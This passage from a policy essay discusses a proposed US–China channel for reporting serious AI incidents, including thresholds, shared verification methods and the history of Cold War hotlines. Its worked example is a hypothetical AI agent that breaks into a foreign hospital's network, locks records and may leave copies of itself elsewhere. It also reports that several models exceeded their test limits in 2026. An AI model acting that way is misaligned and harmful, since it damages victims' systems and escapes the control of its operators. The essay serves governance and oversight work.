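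The company then has to report the incident to its own government. The analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 already requires such reports, but it generally gives companies 15 days to file them, and they go to a state office that has no line to Beijing. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, doubts that the two sides would use the channel effectively. Lim and Kok add that the proposal leaves out private companies. In the hospital case, the company would hold most of the evidence.

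American officials next have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to notify China. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent accessing internet resources in the other country without authorisation. Washington would then call as soon as it learned that the agent had entered the hospital's network. Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, so the call might come only after the records were locked. Triolo's threshold would give the hospital up to two days to protect itself. But models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot all went beyond the limits of their tests in 2026, and his threshold could produce so many calls that officials stopped treating them as urgent. The governments could use both thresholds, with a routine notice between technical offices when an agent gets in and an urgent call when it does harm.

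Finally, both governments need people assigned to make and answer calls. Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but neither runs an office that tests AI models. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, quoted in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), wants the governments to name the responsible departments and expects several would have to coordinate. Lim and Kok recall that US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

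Even if the call gets through, Chinese officials need a reason to believe it, so their technical staff and the Americans need a shared method for checking what happened. The company could list the network addresses its agent used and the time of each action, and Chinese technicians could compare the list with the hospital's records. A match would show where the intrusion came from, but not whether anyone had ordered it. Investigators would also need to see the instructions the company gave the agent, and some proof that nobody had changed them afterwards. Both sides would need the same way to confirm that the agent had stopped, because it might have left copies on other machines. They would also need a common severity scale. Without one, Washington might report an incident as minor while Beijing treats it as an attack on critical infrastructure.

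Researchers could develop much of this method before an emergency. For example, a team in each country could run the same open model in identical simulated hospital networks, exchange logs and check whether the teams agree on what the agent did and how serious it was. This would require their governments' permission, but no secret model or real hospital's data.

No method would remove all suspicion, because a government could order an attack through a private company's agent and then call it an accident. The shared method would make that lie harder to sustain, since the government would have to forge records that match the victim's own.

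### Whether the talks should build confidence or follow pressure

War on the Rocks describes the dialogue and the incident channel as voluntary confidence-building measures. They don't limit either country's AI or include any means of verification, but they can still be useful in a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and Washington used it to prevent miscalculation during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 the two countries agreed to create permanent risk reduction centres, and in 2013 Washington and Moscow extended the centres' work to cyber incidents.

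Either side can also easily abandon such a measure. In 2023, the year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement. War on the Rocks adds that negotiating these measures can become an end in itself, but that rivals can at least get early warning when a country departs from expected behaviour.

The American and Chinese militaries already have a similar channel for encounters at sea. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that officers met in the week of the Shenzhen summit to review a year's experience with the rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. They also held talks on crisis communication in Washington in early November. But even military talks are slow. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*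 (2026) reports that the two militaries were still trying to finish a memorandum on preventing accidents, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. The AI channel is less developed, because nobody has yet written the rules that officials would review each year.

McGuire accepts a dialogue on AI safety but thinks it will achieve little without "maximum pressure". He argues that China wants talks mainly to get technology and will not accept real limits while it believes it can catch up. He would therefore keep chip controls out of the talks and close the loopholes that let Chinese companies smuggle American chips or rent them abroad. He estimates that this could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He thinks Beijing might then want an agreement, because even modest limits on far stronger American systems would benefit China. Beijing would also be more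 likely to comply, because it would fear that superior American AI would detect violations.

This is a serious argument, because it gives China a reason to sign that doesn't depend on goodwill. But Chinese strategists distrust deals with a stronger power, and McGuire himself reports that leading military strategists there think concessions helped bring down the Soviet Union. His main historical example doesn't clearly support him either. He says American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing until the missile crisis frightened both governments, which suggests that shared fear mattered more than the size of either side's lead.

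November provided a small test of whether pressure and talks can go together. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, Washington announced its rule on overseas data centres. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, so Bessent's own department helped to tighten the controls while he led the dialogue. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day, but its account of the summit called for more coordination on AI safety and did not mention chips. People who favour a softer approach might have feared that pressure would end the talks. It didn't, but it also brought no visible Chinese concession. McGuire himself told a panel after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most that current relations allow.

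Many Chinese commentators want the talks to cover more. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, calls for common risk grades and for rules on what each side must report, how fast, and what happens if it doesn't. It also proposes making AI governance part of wider exchanges in which more countries have a say. Abiri, the law professor who criticised deregulation in the name of the race, proposed in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the talks next cover what developers must do before releasing a system.

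A broader agenda would involve more researchers, since common risk grades and pre-release duties require technical work, but it would also be harder to agree on. At the APEC summit Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", although Mint cites a Fox News report in which he said both he and Xi wanted regulations. The governments could start with the risk grades, because the incident channel needs them anyway and neither side would have to accept a world regulator.

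### Who may speak with Chinese experts

Bessent attacked the April panel at which Senator Sanders hosted two Chinese scientists. Five months later he led the official dialogue with China, where his counterpart was Vice Premier He Lifeng, so he can't have objected to every conversation with people close to the Chinese state. Bessent might fairly answer that a minister negotiates for his country and knows what to keep secret, whereas Sanders gave two advisers to Chinese authorities a platform to influence American law.

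But that distinction doesn't settle whether an American university may invite the same scientists to discuss how to test an AI agent. If only officials can safely talk to Chinese experts, the talks will lack many of the people who know how AI systems fail. The US government could solve much of this by stating in writing that it welcomes open research with Chinese colleagues on subjects such as incident reporting. University lawyers can rely on that more easily than on the friendly tone of a summit.

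American political cover for joint research also depends partly on whether the US is ahead in AI. Chan told the AFP news agency that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve talks. If a Chinese model took the lead, he might see such talks as a sign of weakness. Researchers who start a project while they have this cover should therefore plan for how to continue without it.

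### Whether a narrow channel helps open research

A channel limited to serious incidents could still widen scientific contact. Officials need common definitions and ways to examine evidence, and Sun has proposed regular discussions between officials and technical experts. A Chinese scientist who works on tests for runaway agents could tell her university that she is helping carry out an agreement her president made. Her American colleague could do the same, and both would have an office to send their results to.

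Secrecy in official talks could make it harder for researchers to cooperate. Triolo says the official channel's durability will depend on how well it protects sensitive information, but governments might then treat every AI incident as secret, including those that companies have already described in public. A scientist who joined the official work could lose the freedom to publish or to talk frankly with the foreign colleagues whose knowledge made her useful to it. One remedy is to keep details of active incidents inside the channel and develop definitions and test methods in the open.

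Some American supporters of the talks also confirm Chinese fears of spying. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, told an audience in July that dialogue shows Americans what China is achieving in AI. According to Chow, she asked whether the United States wanted to lose its ability to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Researchers at Chinese laboratories who read this will hesitate to describe how their models fail.

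The official AI talks are also vulnerable because they are linked to trade. The current trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027, and a tariff dispute could halt the talks even if both delegations found them useful. Researchers' own meetings should therefore not depend on the schedule of the official talks.

The channel will probably help researchers who work on testing and incidents, and do little for those who study other parts of AI safety. How much it helps the first group will depend on whom the governments send. If both delegations include people who run tests, they can begin to agree on how to recognise a runaway agent. If engineers again face diplomats, the meeting could go much as McGuire says the one in Geneva did.
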